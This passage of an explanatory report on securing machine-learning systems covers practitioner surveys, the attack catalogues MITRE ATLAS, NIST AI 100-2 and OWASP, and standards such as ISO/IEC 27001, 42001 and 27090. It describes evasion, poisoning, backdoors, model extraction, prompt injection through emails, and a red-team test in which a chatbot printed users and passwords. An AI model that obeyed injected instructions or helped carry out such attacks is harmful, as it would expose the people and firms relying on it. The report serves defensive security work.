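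The methods mentioned in this research came from software security. All 28 organisations knew the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of practices for catching flaws before release that Microsoft developed after a computer worm hit its web servers in 2001. Teams with a security process were therefore following one that, like CRISP-DM, predated the problem of attacks on models. Kumar and colleagues argued that the lifecycle needed additions for machine learning, including a public catalogue of attacks, a scoring system for vulnerabilities, and instructions for responding when someone attacks a model. Shukla and colleagues also judged it less effective for systems that keep learning.

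### How many had met an attack

Many practitioners did little simply because they didn't expect an attack. In the start-up interviews, seven of 15 doubted that anyone would have the motive or the ability.

Grosse and colleagues tested this view on a larger scale in their 2022 survey of 139 practitioners. They recruited unpaid participants, mainly by sending direct messages to members of online machine-learning communities. Eighty-two percent of participants said they knew about machine learning, 34.5 percent about security, and 28.7 percent about attacks on machine learning. Half rated the chance of an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months as low or very low, and 17 percent rated it as high or very high.

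Twenty-four people, or 17.3 percent, reported that someone had already circumvented one of their AI systems. Their descriptions reduce this number a great deal:

| What the 24 participants described | Participants |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breaches, probably not specific to AI | 6 |
| Other ordinary attacks, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Nothing clear enough to classify | 9 |

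Two of the three evasion cases were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the participants themselves doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. That leaves three fairly plausible attacks among 139 people. In the most detailed one, a partner company's employees stalled or sabotaged their work labelling training data because they feared that automation would replace them.

The survey also invited people to explain why an attack did or didn't concern them. The most common reason for dismissing poisoning was that outsiders couldn't access the training data. The most common reason for dismissing model theft was the way the model was used, and a few firms replaced their models so often that an old copy would be worth little. These reasons are sensible if true. Participants could also tell real attacks from fake ones to some extent, since they rated an attack that the researchers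 had invented as less relevant than the real ones.

People who knew about attacks on machine learning worried more about them and reported more protective measures. Grosse and colleagues caution that knowledge could cause worry, or worry could lead people to read more. Firms that had already suffered a circumvention also had more measures in place, which suggests that some acted only afterwards. The sample is limited because nine people declined to take part, feeling they knew too little or finding the topic irrelevant, and up to 35 participants may have been academics without industry experience.

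### How much an outsider could reach

Between April and July 2023, much of the same team ran a second survey to find out what an attacker could access. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compares answers from 271 practitioners, collected through social media, LinkedIn and online groups, with what academic papers assume.

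Of the participants, 71.6 percent said that third parties had no access to their training data, and 6.6 percent said that the data was public. Deployed models were more exposed. About a third of participants let outsiders both submit inputs and see the results, which in principle is enough for an evasion or model extraction attack. A quarter allowed no outside access at all.

Academic attacks often assumed a level of access that few firms reported. In a review of 16 poisoning papers, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter between 10 and 30 percent of the training data. Few firms were in that range, because they tended to take either much of their data from public sources or none. Attacks in eight evasion papers needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8 percent of participants reported a limit in that range, while 15.6 percent allowed fewer than 100 queries and about as many set no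 limit.

Even if outsiders cannot access a finished dataset, they may have altered the data at its source. Among participants whose training data was inaccessible, 10 percent had taken more than three quarters of it from public sources. Nearly half of all participants had further trained someone else's model, which could have contained a backdoor.

Knowledge of security had no measurable link with how much access a firm gave outsiders. Grosse and colleagues suggest that access may depend instead on the business model or the application. For example, a firm that sells predictions over the internet has to accept queries, even if its engineers understand model extraction well.

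These findings are based on what practitioners reported, and the researchers did not test the systems by attacking them. The researchers put the margin of error at about 6 percent, but that figure assumes a random sample, and theirs was not random. They also did not send the questionnaire to people who worked only with products like ChatGPT, so the survey leaves out many firms that build on other companies' language models.

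### Newer and thinner evidence

Research on practitioners since then is much weaker. The survey Kakkad and colleagues published in February 2026 had only 12 participants, recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and through a university's alumni network. Five of the 12 had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. The main finding was that a background in security was associated with concern about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning was not. But the researchers ran six such tests on 12 people, so some links could have appeared by chance. After a standard correction for this, only one link remains statistically significant, and it concerns privacy rather than security.

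OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response guide* (2025) cites a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, in which fewer than half of organisations were working to reduce the security risks of generative AI. "Working to reduce" could mean anything from sending a staff memo to running a dedicated testing team.

### Was it reasonable to wait?

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese and colleagues, makes the best-known case for scepticism. A gradient here measures how a small change to each part of an input would affect the model's answer, and many academic evasion attacks use it to find the most damaging change. Grosse and colleagues draw on the paper's argument in their 2023 survey, saying that attackers in practice don't need such complex methods and that they weigh costs against benefits, as defenders do.

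A firm can make the same calculation. Suppose a lender puts the chance of a serious attack on its model at 2 percent a year and the damage at €500,000. The expected loss is €10,000 a year, so a testing programme that costs €50,000 a year isn't worth the money even if it stops every attack. Limiting queries at a cost of €2,000 a year pays for itself if it prevents a fifth of that loss.

The weak point in this estimate is the 2 percent chance. If the lender bases it on past incidents but notices only one attack in five, the true chance is 10 percent and the expected loss is €50,000, provided the missed attacks do as much damage as the ones it notices. The interviews suggest that firms did miss attacks, since security engineers mostly had no means of detecting them and managers couldn't tell a manipulated output from a merely unusual one. Respondents to the 2023 survey rated how likely they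 were to notice an attack, from 1 to 100, but the researchers discarded the answers because they were spread so evenly around the middle.

Apruzzese's title may be right that real attackers don't compute gradients, but they can still fool models and do harm without them. A cybersecurity worker in the start-up interviews had seen plenty of criminals commit semi-automated fraud by exploiting gaps in AI systems, probably without having heard of adversarial machine learning. A participant in the 2022 survey described users who tested comments to learn what would trigger a spam filter, then shared the results.

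Researchers have since collected more cases. *Position* (2024), which proposes a common way to report AI security incidents, cites recent evidence of attacks on real systems. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse and colleagues (2024) assembled 32 incidents. These show that such attacks happen, but not how often, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported. Many resulted from a failure to follow established security and privacy practices. This partly supports the sceptics, because a firm with poor access control should probably fix that before paying for specialised tests.

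In 2023, waiting was defensible for a firm that collected its own data and kept outsiders away from its model. It was harder to defend for the third or so of firms that let outsiders query their models and see the answers, especially when those outsiders could profit from a wrong answer.

Language models further weaken the case for waiting, because they are open to prompt injection. This attack requires no mathematics and no access to the training data, and may take only one email that an assistant will read. It was not among the 11 attacks that Kumar and colleagues listed for their respondents in 2020.

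## Catalogues of attacks: MITRE ATLAS, OWASP and the NIST taxonomy

After their 2020 interviews, Kumar and colleagues called for a public catalogue of attacks on machine learning, among other additions. Such catalogues became the first kind of AI-specific security guidance to mature. The best known are MITRE's ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy, and OWASP's Top 10 for applications built on language models. All three are free and voluntary.

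### How ATLAS works

In October 2020, Microsoft, MITRE and partners including IBM, Nvidia and Bosch published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. They laid it out like MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, so that security analysts would find it familiar. MITRE developed the matrix into ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists releases going back to June 2021.

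ATLAS has five kinds of entry, which the security vendor Vectra AI describes in *MITRE ATLAS explained*. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at one stage of an attack, such as gaining a first foothold. A technique is a method of achieving it, and a sub-technique is a variant of that method. A mitigation is a measure against particular techniques. A case study breaks a past attack down into the techniques used. Some of the attacks were criminal incidents and others were exercises by researchers, so the number of case studies isn't a count of crimes.

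The abuse of Microsoft's chatbot Tay by Twitter users in 2016 is one of the recorded cases. In general terms, ATLAS encodes it in four steps, each pairing a tactic with a technique:

1. **Access to the model.** The users reached the model through the public product, by sending Tay messages.
2. **Initial access.** Tay learned from its conversations, so the users could get their own text into its training data. ATLAS treats this as a compromise of the data supply chain.
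3. **Persistence.** By repeating offensive language, they poisoned the training data, and the effect outlasted any single conversation.
4. **Impact.** Tay began to produce abuse itself, which ATLAS classifies as eroding the model's integrity.

A team with a similar product can look through these steps for one it could block, perhaps by having a person check conversations before the model learns from them. Fitting an incident to the catalogue takes some judgement, though. Some of Tay's posts, for example, came from a feature that repeated whatever a user typed, which isn't poisoning.

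### Current size and rapid growth

ATLAS has grown quickly since the autumn of 2025:

| Type of entry | September 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Techniques and sub-techniques | 112 | 140 | 170 |
| Mitigations | 26 | 32 | 35 |
| Case studies | 33 | 42 | 57 |

The September figures come from MITRE itself, the February figures from an explanatory page, *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), and the August figures from EC-Council, a training and certification body. EC-Council's count of 170 techniques almost certainly includes sub-techniques, since ATLAS had only 84 full techniques in February.

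Much of the growth concerns AI agents. Zenity, a company that secures them, helped MITRE add 14 agent techniques in October 2025, according to Vectra AI. An online profile titled *MITRE Corporation* lists at least 18 more techniques in January 2026 and another seven in February from an investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The exact timing is uncertain, because Vectra AI says ATLAS reached 84 techniques in November 2025, before the 2026 additions.

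Over the eleven months in the table, attack entries grew by 52 percent and mitigations by 35 percent. MITRE can add entries simply by splitting an existing technique into narrower ones, so the growth in attack entries doesn't measure how much more dangerous AI systems became.

A longer list is also harder to use. In version 5.0.0, MITRE added a rating of the evidence for each technique. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, and higher ratings require a demonstration on a realistic system or use by a real attacker. Cunningham (2026) reports that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research partnership with industry, later helped add a filter for these ratings. A small firm can therefore start with the techniques that attackers have used and leave laboratory results for later.

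### How NIST sorts attacks

ATLAS follows an attack from step to step, whereas NIST classifies what kind of attack it is. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, set out the current final edition of NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2e2025. They classify each attack by five things:

- the type of AI system, which is either predictive (it classifies or forecasts) or generative (it produces text, images or other content);
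- the stage of the life cycle at which the attack happens, such as training or deployment;
- the attacker's goal;
- the attacker's capabilities, meaning what he can access or change;
- the attacker's knowledge of the model and how it learned.

An applicant who invents an income to mislead the bank's loan default model is attacking a predictive system after deployment. He wants the model to give a wrong answer, which would violate its integrity. He can submit applications but can't change the training data, and he knows nothing about the model's internals, so NIST's taxonomy classes the attack as black-box evasion. If a former employee gave him a copy of the model, he could calculate in advance which false details would work best, and the attack would become white-box evasion.

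A bribed employee at the bank's data supplier attacks at the training stage instead. If he plants records so that certain applicants get approved, he also violates integrity. If he corrupts so many records that the model becomes useless to everyone, NIST counts that as a violation of availability. The bank would look for different signs in each case, because ordinary tests would reveal a useless model but might miss planted approvals.

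For generative systems, NIST adds another attacker goal called misuse, in which someone gets around the operator's restrictions on the model, for example to make a chatbot write malware.

### What the identifiers are for

Each attack in the NIST taxonomy has an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion. People use different names for the same attack, and the identifiers let a tester, a supplier and an auditor check that they mean the same thing. NIST also uses the identifiers in its control overlays for AI.

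Some attacks appear under several goals, so the index in the 2025 edition has 36 entries for attacks but only 23 different identifiers. Prompt injection keeps one identifier wherever it appears, but model poisoning has three, and a team that looks up only one of them could easily miss the other two. Kiribuchi and colleagues complain that such overlaps make the taxonomy less useful to practitioners. They also point out that indirect prompt injection and "misaligned outputs" describe the same attacks from the point of view of different goals.

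In June 2025, NIST noted on the edition's web page that it had found an error on the page where the index begins and would deal with it in a later revision.

### From the first draft to SP 2400-102

NIST (2019) released its first draft taxonomy in October 2019, a year before the Threat Matrix, and replaced it in March 2023 with a draft of AI 100-2. The final version followed in January 2024. For the March 2025 edition, NIST restructured the part on generative AI and added the index. NIST planned to update the taxonomy every year after that.

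On 9 November 2026, 20 months after the previous edition, NIST published the initial public draft of the next one, SP 2400-102e2026. It has the same title but says "SI" where the earlier edition said "AI". NIST is accepting comments until 18 December 2026, so the draft may still change, and AI 100-2e2025 remains the latest final text.

In its announcement, NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them. The draft has a separate index of these attacks in addition to the general index. This fills a gap, since the 2025 edition has less than a page on agent security.

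### The limits of known defences

Vassilev and colleagues describe defences alongside the attacks and warn that widely used defences have limits. Part of the 2025 edition covers trade-offs between robustness and other qualities, theoretical limits, and the difficulty of evaluating defences.

Adversarial training, a standard defence against evasion, illustrates all three. At each step of training, the developers search for the small change to an input that most increases the model's error, and train the model to answer correctly anyway. In effect, they minimise the adversarial risk instead of the ordinary risk. The search slows training, and the model is often less accurate on normal inputs. As with retraining on stickered stop signs, the protection applies mainly to the kinds of change the developers searched for.

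Formal verification gives a firmer guarantee, but the proof covers only changes within the limits the developers set, and verifying big models takes a lot of computation.

Evaluating a defence is hard because an attacker can adapt to it. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. They designed attacks that broke six completely and a seventh partly. A defence that stops every known attack may therefore still fail against a new one.

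Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends on what the system does. This is reasonable, but the bank still has to decide whether a defence justifies losing two points of accuracy.

### The OWASP Top 10

OWASP wrote its Top 10 for developers who need a short list. For the first edition, in August 2023, nearly 500 volunteers took part. They wrote up 43 possible entries and cut them to ten in several rounds of voting. The 2025 edition, which OWASP released in November 2024, contains:

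1. Prompt injection.
2. Disclosure of sensitive information.
3. Supply chain weaknesses, such as a tampered model or an outdated package.
4. Poisoning of data or models.
5. Improper output handling, where another program runs or displays the model's output without checking it.
6. Excessive agency, where the model has more tools or permissions than its task requires.
7. Leakage of the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model.
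8. Weaknesses in the search indexes that supply the model with documents.
9. Misinformation.
10. Unbounded consumption, where users run up the operator's costs or overload the service.

Each entry has a description, common examples, advice on prevention, sample attack scenarios and references, often to matching ATLAS techniques. The 2025 list added entries for system prompt leakage and search index weaknesses, and dropped the separate entries for insecure plug-ins and model theft. OWASP now treats copying a model through repeated queries as part of unbounded consumption. Disclosure of sensitive information rose from sixth place to second.

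Kiribuchi and colleagues praise the list for turning complex ideas into clear advice, but note that it contains little about what an attacker needs to know or be able to do. It also covers only language models. The bank would find poisoning there, but nothing about an applicant who invents an income to get past a loan model.

The OWASP AI Exchange, a separate project started by the software security specialist Rob van der Veer, has a wider scope. It is a long online guide that covers all kinds of AI, and volunteers revise it continuously. It groups threats by whether they arise through use of the system, during development, or from conventional attacks on the running system, and it matches them with controls such as query rate limits. It doesn't rank the threats, but it is usually more helpful than the Top 10 for a team that wants to know what to do about an attack. OWASP also has a list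 for agents.

### Comparing coverage

In 2025, Kiribuchi and colleagues matched the attacks in their own guide, which they had drawn from research papers and other references, with the entries in NIST's taxonomy and ATLAS. Some of their results were:

| Attack | NIST taxonomy | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | Yes | Yes |
| Membership inference | Yes | Yes |
| Attribute inference | Under "reconstruction" | No |
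| Property inference | Yes | No |
| Evasion | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt injection | Six identifiers | Four techniques |
| Code injection through a model file | No | Yes |
| Adversarial fine-tuning (further training that removes a model's safeguards) | No | No |

The differences mostly reflect the purpose of each catalogue. NIST's taxonomy covers attacks that exploit how models learn from data, so it excludes a malicious model file that runs an ordinary program. MITRE catalogues what intruders do, which includes using such files. Attribute and property inference are well known in the research literature, but there are few cases of criminals using them.

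The comparison predates much of ATLAS's growth, so MITRE may have closed some of the gaps since then.

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) compares the catalogues on seven dimensions. It rates ATLAS "no" for multimodal systems and for systems with several agents or tools, and rates NIST's taxonomy "partial" on six of the seven. Cisco's own framework gets a "yes" on all seven. Cisco isn't a neutral judge, since it is presenting a rival framework, and at least one rating looks wrong. MITRE had added its 14 agent techniques to ATLAS about two months before the report came out in December 2025, so "partial" would have been a fairer rating for systems with several agents or tools.

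### Using a catalogue to model threats

These catalogues list attacks on AI systems in general. To find out which ones matter for its own system, a team has to work through the system's design and ask what an attacker could do at each point, which is called threat modelling. A common aid is STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised in the late 1990s. The letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (being able to deny an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

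*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) adapts each STRIDE category to AI. Spoofing becomes impersonating a trusted model, and tampering becomes poisoning. Repudiation becomes losing the records that would link an output to its source. Information disclosure becomes model inversion, denial of service becomes exhausting computing resources, and elevation of privilege becomes getting around a model's safety training.

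The team first maps how data flows through the system and marks each point where data enters or leaves a part that behaves unpredictably. It then goes through the six categories at each point, draws a tree of the steps an attacker would need, and chooses remedies according to a risk score. The score is likelihood times impact, each rated from 1 to 5, and 20 or more counts as critical.

The six adapted categories don't include evasion or model extraction, although the researchers recommend a tool for testing evasion. A team that relied only on these categories could finish reviewing a loan model without considering that an applicant might be dishonest.

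Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried the method on a test chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company and read customers' emails. They wrote 50 hostile prompts and ran each three times. At first, 80 percent of the attacks succeeded. After the researchers removed markup from retrieved documents and put clear markers around the emails, 15 percent did.

This is weak evidence for the method. The researchers tested one chatbot and don't report any new attacks designed to defeat the remedies. Their threat model identified prompt injection as a critical risk, but that is already the first entry in the OWASP list. Some of the results by type of attack, such as 85 percent, are impossible with 30 attempts, so the researchers probably rounded them. In the most dramatic example, the chatbot printed a list of users and passwords. The paper doesn't describe a user database connected to the chatbot,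 so the model may have made them up.

The remedies required few resources, and successful attacks fell by more than rounding can explain. But about one attack in seven still worked, and an attacker can usually try more than once.

### Controls, delays and opinions

One criticism of the catalogues is that they don't tell readers what to do. *MITRE Corporation* describes ATLAS as a list of attacks without specifications for defensive controls, and Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz object that it has no steps for assessing a system. This is largely true of ATLAS. Its mitigations are general measures, and an auditor would have to decide what counts as implementing most of them before checking them. The criticism is less true of the OWASP Top 10, which gives advice on prevention, and hardly true of the AI Exchange.

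The catalogues also lag behind the technology. In March 2026, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told NIST in its *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* that existing frameworks didn't fully address the national security vulnerabilities that agents introduce. NIST published its draft on agents eight months later. MITRE was much faster with OpenClaw, but a technique that it adds within weeks of an incident may rest on a single case. NIST's slower process leaves more time for review, which matters when other documents depend on the wording.

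The complaint that catalogues rank threats by opinion applies mainly to OWASP, since MITRE and NIST don't rank attacks. Volunteers tend to vote for threats they have recently seen or read about. But nobody has reliable figures on how often each attack happens, so informed opinion may be the best basis for now. Risk scores also depend on opinion. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz gave prompt injection 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, for a score of 20, which counts as critical. A likelihood of 3 would have made the score 15, one grade lower. They acknowledge that different assessors could reach different scores.

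The best argument for the catalogues is that people need a common vocabulary before they can agree on controls. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a technology consultancy's assessment, says that without one, teams often overlook security risks or treat them as a box-ticking exercise. The start-up employees who took a "backdoor" to be a malicious Python package lacked this common vocabulary. NIST lists its taxonomy as directly related to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, and a control against "evasion" is useful only if everyone agrees what the word means.

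So far, the catalogues use different vocabularies. If a bank's security team uses ATLAS and its auditors use NIST's identifiers, the bank needs a table to translate between them, and someone has to update it whenever either list changes.

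## Risk frameworks, management systems and industry control sets

Organisation-wide frameworks address decisions that a catalogue of attacks does not cover. A bank that has read about poisoning, for example, still has to decide who should deal with it, how much to spend, and when the work is good enough. Standards bodies, NIST and industry groups have written several such frameworks. All are voluntary, but a customer can require any of them in a contract.

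### ISO/IEC 27001 as the baseline

ISO/IEC 27001 is the general standard for managing information security, and its current edition dates from October 2022. A firm that adopts it assesses the risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its information, then chooses controls to reduce them. The firm checks its chosen controls against the 93 in the standard's annex and gives a reason for including or omitting each one.

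The list has no controls specific to trained models. But weights and training data are information, so a firm can enter them in its inventory of assets and apply the ordinary controls to them. Applied to the bank's loan model and its email assistant, the controls reach some attacks much better than others:

| Threat | Controls that help | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the weights from a server | Access control, encryption, logging | Little, if the bank has listed the weights as an asset |
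| A malicious package enters the training program | Supplier checks, secure development | Backdoors in a downloaded model, which a malware scanner won't find |
| A supplier delivers poisoned records | Supplier agreements and reviews | How to recognise false records that look plausible |
| An applicant evades the loan model | Security testing, in general terms | Tests with inputs designed to fool the model |
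| A competitor extracts the model through queries | Access control, monitoring | Which patterns of queries are suspicious |
| An outsider infers who was in the training data | Privacy and data leakage controls | Leaks through the model's normal answers |
| An email hijacks the assistant | Limits on access rights | How to stop the model from following the email |

One of the 93 controls reads: "Security testing processes shall be defined and implemented in the development life cycle." As evidence of compliance, the bank could show an auditor its test plan, the results and a record of the flaws it fixed. An ordinary penetration test of the website might well satisfy the auditor, even if nobody had tested the model with inputs designed to cause errors.

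The risk assessment could close this gap, because a bank that lists evasion as a risk then has to decide how to treat it. But someone involved in the assessment must have heard of evasion, and that could not be assumed at the organisations Kumar and colleagues interviewed in 2020.

*How to handle artificial intelligence threats using ISO 27001*, a guide from the vendor Advisera, is more optimistic. It lists model extraction, model inversion and data poisoning among the threats to AI, and recommends the standard as a guide to policies, access control and encryption. Those measures protect stored files but do much less to stop a paying customer from extracting the model through its public interface.

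### NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

NIST released the AI RMF on 26 January 2023, after public workshops and several drafts (NIST, *AI Risk Management Framework*). The framework covers every kind of harm from AI and divides the work into four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets policies and assigns responsibility. Under Map, it describes a system's purpose and context and identifies the risks. Under Measure, it tests and tracks those risks, and under Manage, it decides what to do about them.

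NIST's framework lists "secure and resilient" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A secure system maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability when someone tries to gain unauthorised access. A resilient system keeps working, or fails safely, when something unexpected happens. NIST mentions evasion, data poisoning and the theft of models or training data through a system's interface as common concerns.

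The main item on security is Measure 2.7, under which an AI system's security and resilience "are evaluated and documented". The bank could meet this with a description of its tests and their results. Even the hypothetical loan model whose accuracy fell to 35 percent under attack would meet it if the bank documented that figure. The Manage function should then lead the bank to fix, restrict or abandon the model, but the bank sets its own risk tolerance.

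The Generative AI Profile, which NIST published on 26 July 2024, is more specific. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, counts twelve risk areas and more than two hundred suggested actions, each tied to one of the four functions. Information security is one of the twelve. Under Measure 2.7, NIST suggests that organisations "perform AI red-teaming", in which testers act as attackers, and lists prompt injection, poisoning, membership inference and model extraction among the attacks to try. A firm could show a report of the attacks it tried, the success rate of each and the changes it made. The profile doesn't set a maximum acceptable success rate.

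In August 2026, the online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) carried a notice that a new version was in progress. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. That would affect items such as Govern 3, on workforce diversity, but it gives no reason to change Measure 2.7, on security and resilience.

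*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts the framework for developers of the largest models. This voluntary guidance from the University of California, Berkeley, lists minimum steps, including adversarial testing and risk limits that the developer sets in advance. It adds resources on protecting model weights to Measure 2.7 and warns that removing a backdoor from a finished model may be impossible. Under the guidance, developers should also track important risks that they can't yet measure, such as poisoning. This is sensible, because risks without a number are easily left out of management reports. NIST has also drafted a Cyber AI Profile that links AI to its general Cybersecurity Framework.

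### ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management system standard that does for AI roughly what ISO/IEC 27001 does for information security. Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. Dhiman explains that it has the same structure as ISO/IEC 27001 and the quality standard ISO 9001, so a firm can run all three together and obtain certification to each.

Clause 6.1 requires a risk assessment, and also an impact assessment where an AI system could seriously affect people. Clause 8 requires the firm to carry out these assessments in its operations, and clause 9 requires it to use internal audits and management reviews to check that the management system works. An annex adds 38 controls under nine objectives. Several are relevant to security, including those on testing, event logs, suppliers and data quality. The accompanying guidance on operating an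 AI system mentions data poisoning, model stealing and model inversion, but leaves the firm to choose its defences.

One control requires "a process for recording the provenance of data". To meet it, the bank could show a written procedure and, for a sample of its loan records, who supplied them, when they arrived and who changed them. Like the data reports in CRISP-DM, this provenance information would help more after a poisoning attack than before one, because a bribed employee at the supplier can send false loan records with accurate provenance information.

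ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, is guidance on managing AI risk. It adapts ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, and follows the usual cycle of identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risks. It relates this cycle to the stages of an AI system's life. Because it contains recommendations and no requirements, an auditor can't certify a firm against it. A firm that uses it would normally keep a risk register. The bank's register might list dishonest applicants as a risk, with a named owner, a rating, a planned test and a review date.

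### How ISO/IEC 5338 goes beyond CRISP-DM

ISO/IEC 5338, published in December 2023, describes the life cycle processes of an AI system. It adapts processes from two established standards for systems and software engineering and adds three new ones: knowledge acquisition, AI data engineering and continuous validation. Continuous validation means repeatedly testing whether a deployed model still performs acceptably.

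This starting point explains most of the difference from CRISP-DM. Software engineers had long needed processes for suppliers, operation and disposal, whereas the data miners behind CRISP-DM often finished a project by handing over a report. The last column below shows how the bank could use each process against an attacker:

| Missing or thin in CRISP-DM | Process in ISO/IEC 5338 | Possible use for the bank |
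|---|---|---|
| Buying data and models | Acquisition | Ask the supplier who can alter the records |
| Keeping track of versions | Configuration management | Confirm that the final dataset is the one the team checked |
| Reviewing risks throughout the project | Risk management | Add new kinds of attacker as they appear |
| Working on the system after launch | Operation, maintenance, continuous validation | Repeat the tests with hostile inputs after each update |
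| Retiring the system | Disposal | Delete the old weights and close the query interface |

A bank could demonstrate continuous validation with dated test results, the thresholds it had set beforehand, and a record of what staff did when the model fell below them.

ISO/IEC 5338 is a process model, not a security standard. A team could follow all of its processes and still test only for non-malicious changes in the data. CRISP-ML(Q) has the same weakness. The bank can use the standard to schedule tests with hostile inputs, but the security team has to supply those inputs.

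### ISO/IEC 27090, the new guidance on attacks

ISO/IEC 27090, the ISO/IEC document that deals most directly with attacks, came out only on 14 October 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), a record from the Serbian standards body. The committee responsible for information security standards had begun work on it in 2022. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090* (2025), the German standards body's record of the draft, shows that the public could comment until 9 July 2025.

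The standard is for organisations of any size that develop or use AI systems. Its official scope is to "provide information to organizations" about the consequences of AI-specific threats and how to detect and mitigate them, so it is guidance and has no list of requirements for an auditor to check. A firm could show that it had used the guidance by recording, for each attack the standard covers, whether it applied to the system and what the firm did about it.

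DIN lists the draft under the title "Guidance for addressing security threats to artificial intelligence systems", and the final title adds "compromises". According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, an independent commentary, the document spends about a page on each of at least a dozen attacks, explaining how the attack works, what damage it can do, and how to detect and mitigate it. The attacks include data and model poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model inversion, model theft and prompt injection. Clause 7 covers how mitigations interact with the threats and with one another, which matters because a measure against one attack can affect another.

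Annex A of ISO/IEC 27090 maps the attacks to the parts of an AI system and to life cycle stages based on ISO/IEC 5338. A team could take its processes from ISO/IEC 5338 and the attacks to consider at each stage from ISO/IEC 27090. Annex B covers AI-specific versions of conventional attacks, and Annex C covers federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their data.

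ISO27001security criticises the standard for largely ignoring accidents and insiders, and says it may rely too much on detection. Insiders matter to the bank because an employee who can edit the training data could corrupt it without a sophisticated attack. The access controls in ISO/IEC 27001 can cover much of that risk. The concern about detection is also reasonable, because measures such as differential privacy work whether or not anyone notices the attacker. By December 2026 the standard had been available for about two months, too short a time to tell whether it helps.

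### Industry control sets

Google announced its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in June 2023. It began as six broad principles, the first of which is to "expand strong security foundations to the AI ecosystem". A firm could show that it follows this principle by pointing to AI models in its asset inventory, access reviews and incident response procedures. The principle has no score or threshold, so in practice the firm decides for itself whether that is enough.

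Google later made SAIF more concrete with a questionnaire and a risk map. The map links each risk to controls and to the party that should apply them, either the model's creator or its user. In July 2024, Google and other companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, founded the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) under OASIS Open, an industry standards consortium. Google gave the data behind its risk map to CoSAI in 2025 so that other members could help maintain it. Following CoSAI's publications is voluntary. As suppliers, its members know a great deal about how AI systems fail, but they also have an interest in controls that they can easily meet.

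The Cloud Security Alliance, another industry association, released its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025. The first version had 243 control objectives in 18 domains, one of them on model security. The matrix grew out of the alliance's Cloud Controls Matrix, which includes the instruction to "employ the least privilege principle when implementing information system access". To show that the assistant that reads email follows this principle, a firm could provide a list of the tools the assistant can use, a reason for each permission, and a test in which the assistant tries to send mail and fails.

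The matrix also assigns controls to different parties, such as the cloud provider, the model provider and the firm that builds the application. This addresses a problem that Kumar and colleagues found in 2020, when some customers assumed their suppliers had dealt with attacks on models. The matrix comes with a questionnaire that customers can give their suppliers, but a supplier's "yes" is weak evidence without a test result or a document to support it.

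### A study that scored the gaps

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) attempts to measure how well general AI frameworks protect a system when organisations treat them as security guidance. It examines three voluntary documents: the AI RMF with its playbook, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) toolkit on AI and data protection, and the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI).

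Between May 2023 and May 2024, five researchers read the documents line by line, looking for recommendations that could weaken security if followed as written. They sorted these concerns by cause, such as an ambiguous phrase or a process without enough detail, and rated each one's probability from 1 to 5 and severity from 1 to 4. Four industry experts then reviewed a selection of the concerns, and the researchers dropped any that fewer than three experts supported.

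They ended up with 136 concerns and multiplied probability by severity to give each a risk score. The average was 10.54 for the AI RMF, 10.10 for the ICO toolkit and 9.21 for ALTAI, out of a possible 20. The headline figure is the "compliance-security gap":

gap = concerns rated high or extremely high ÷ all concerns × 100

The published gaps don't match the counts in the same paper:

| | AI RMF | ICO toolkit | ALTAI |
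|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns | 78 | 30 | 28 |
| Rated high or extremely high | 49 | 19 | 17 |
| Published gap | 69.23% | 80.00% | 75.00% |
| Gap calculated from the counts | 62.8% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

With the correct arithmetic, the three documents' figures are nearly the same, and the ICO toolkit no longer stands out. The paper's discussion also gives a third figure for the AI RMF, 56.41 percent, and one of its tables swaps the counts for the AI RMF and ALTAI.

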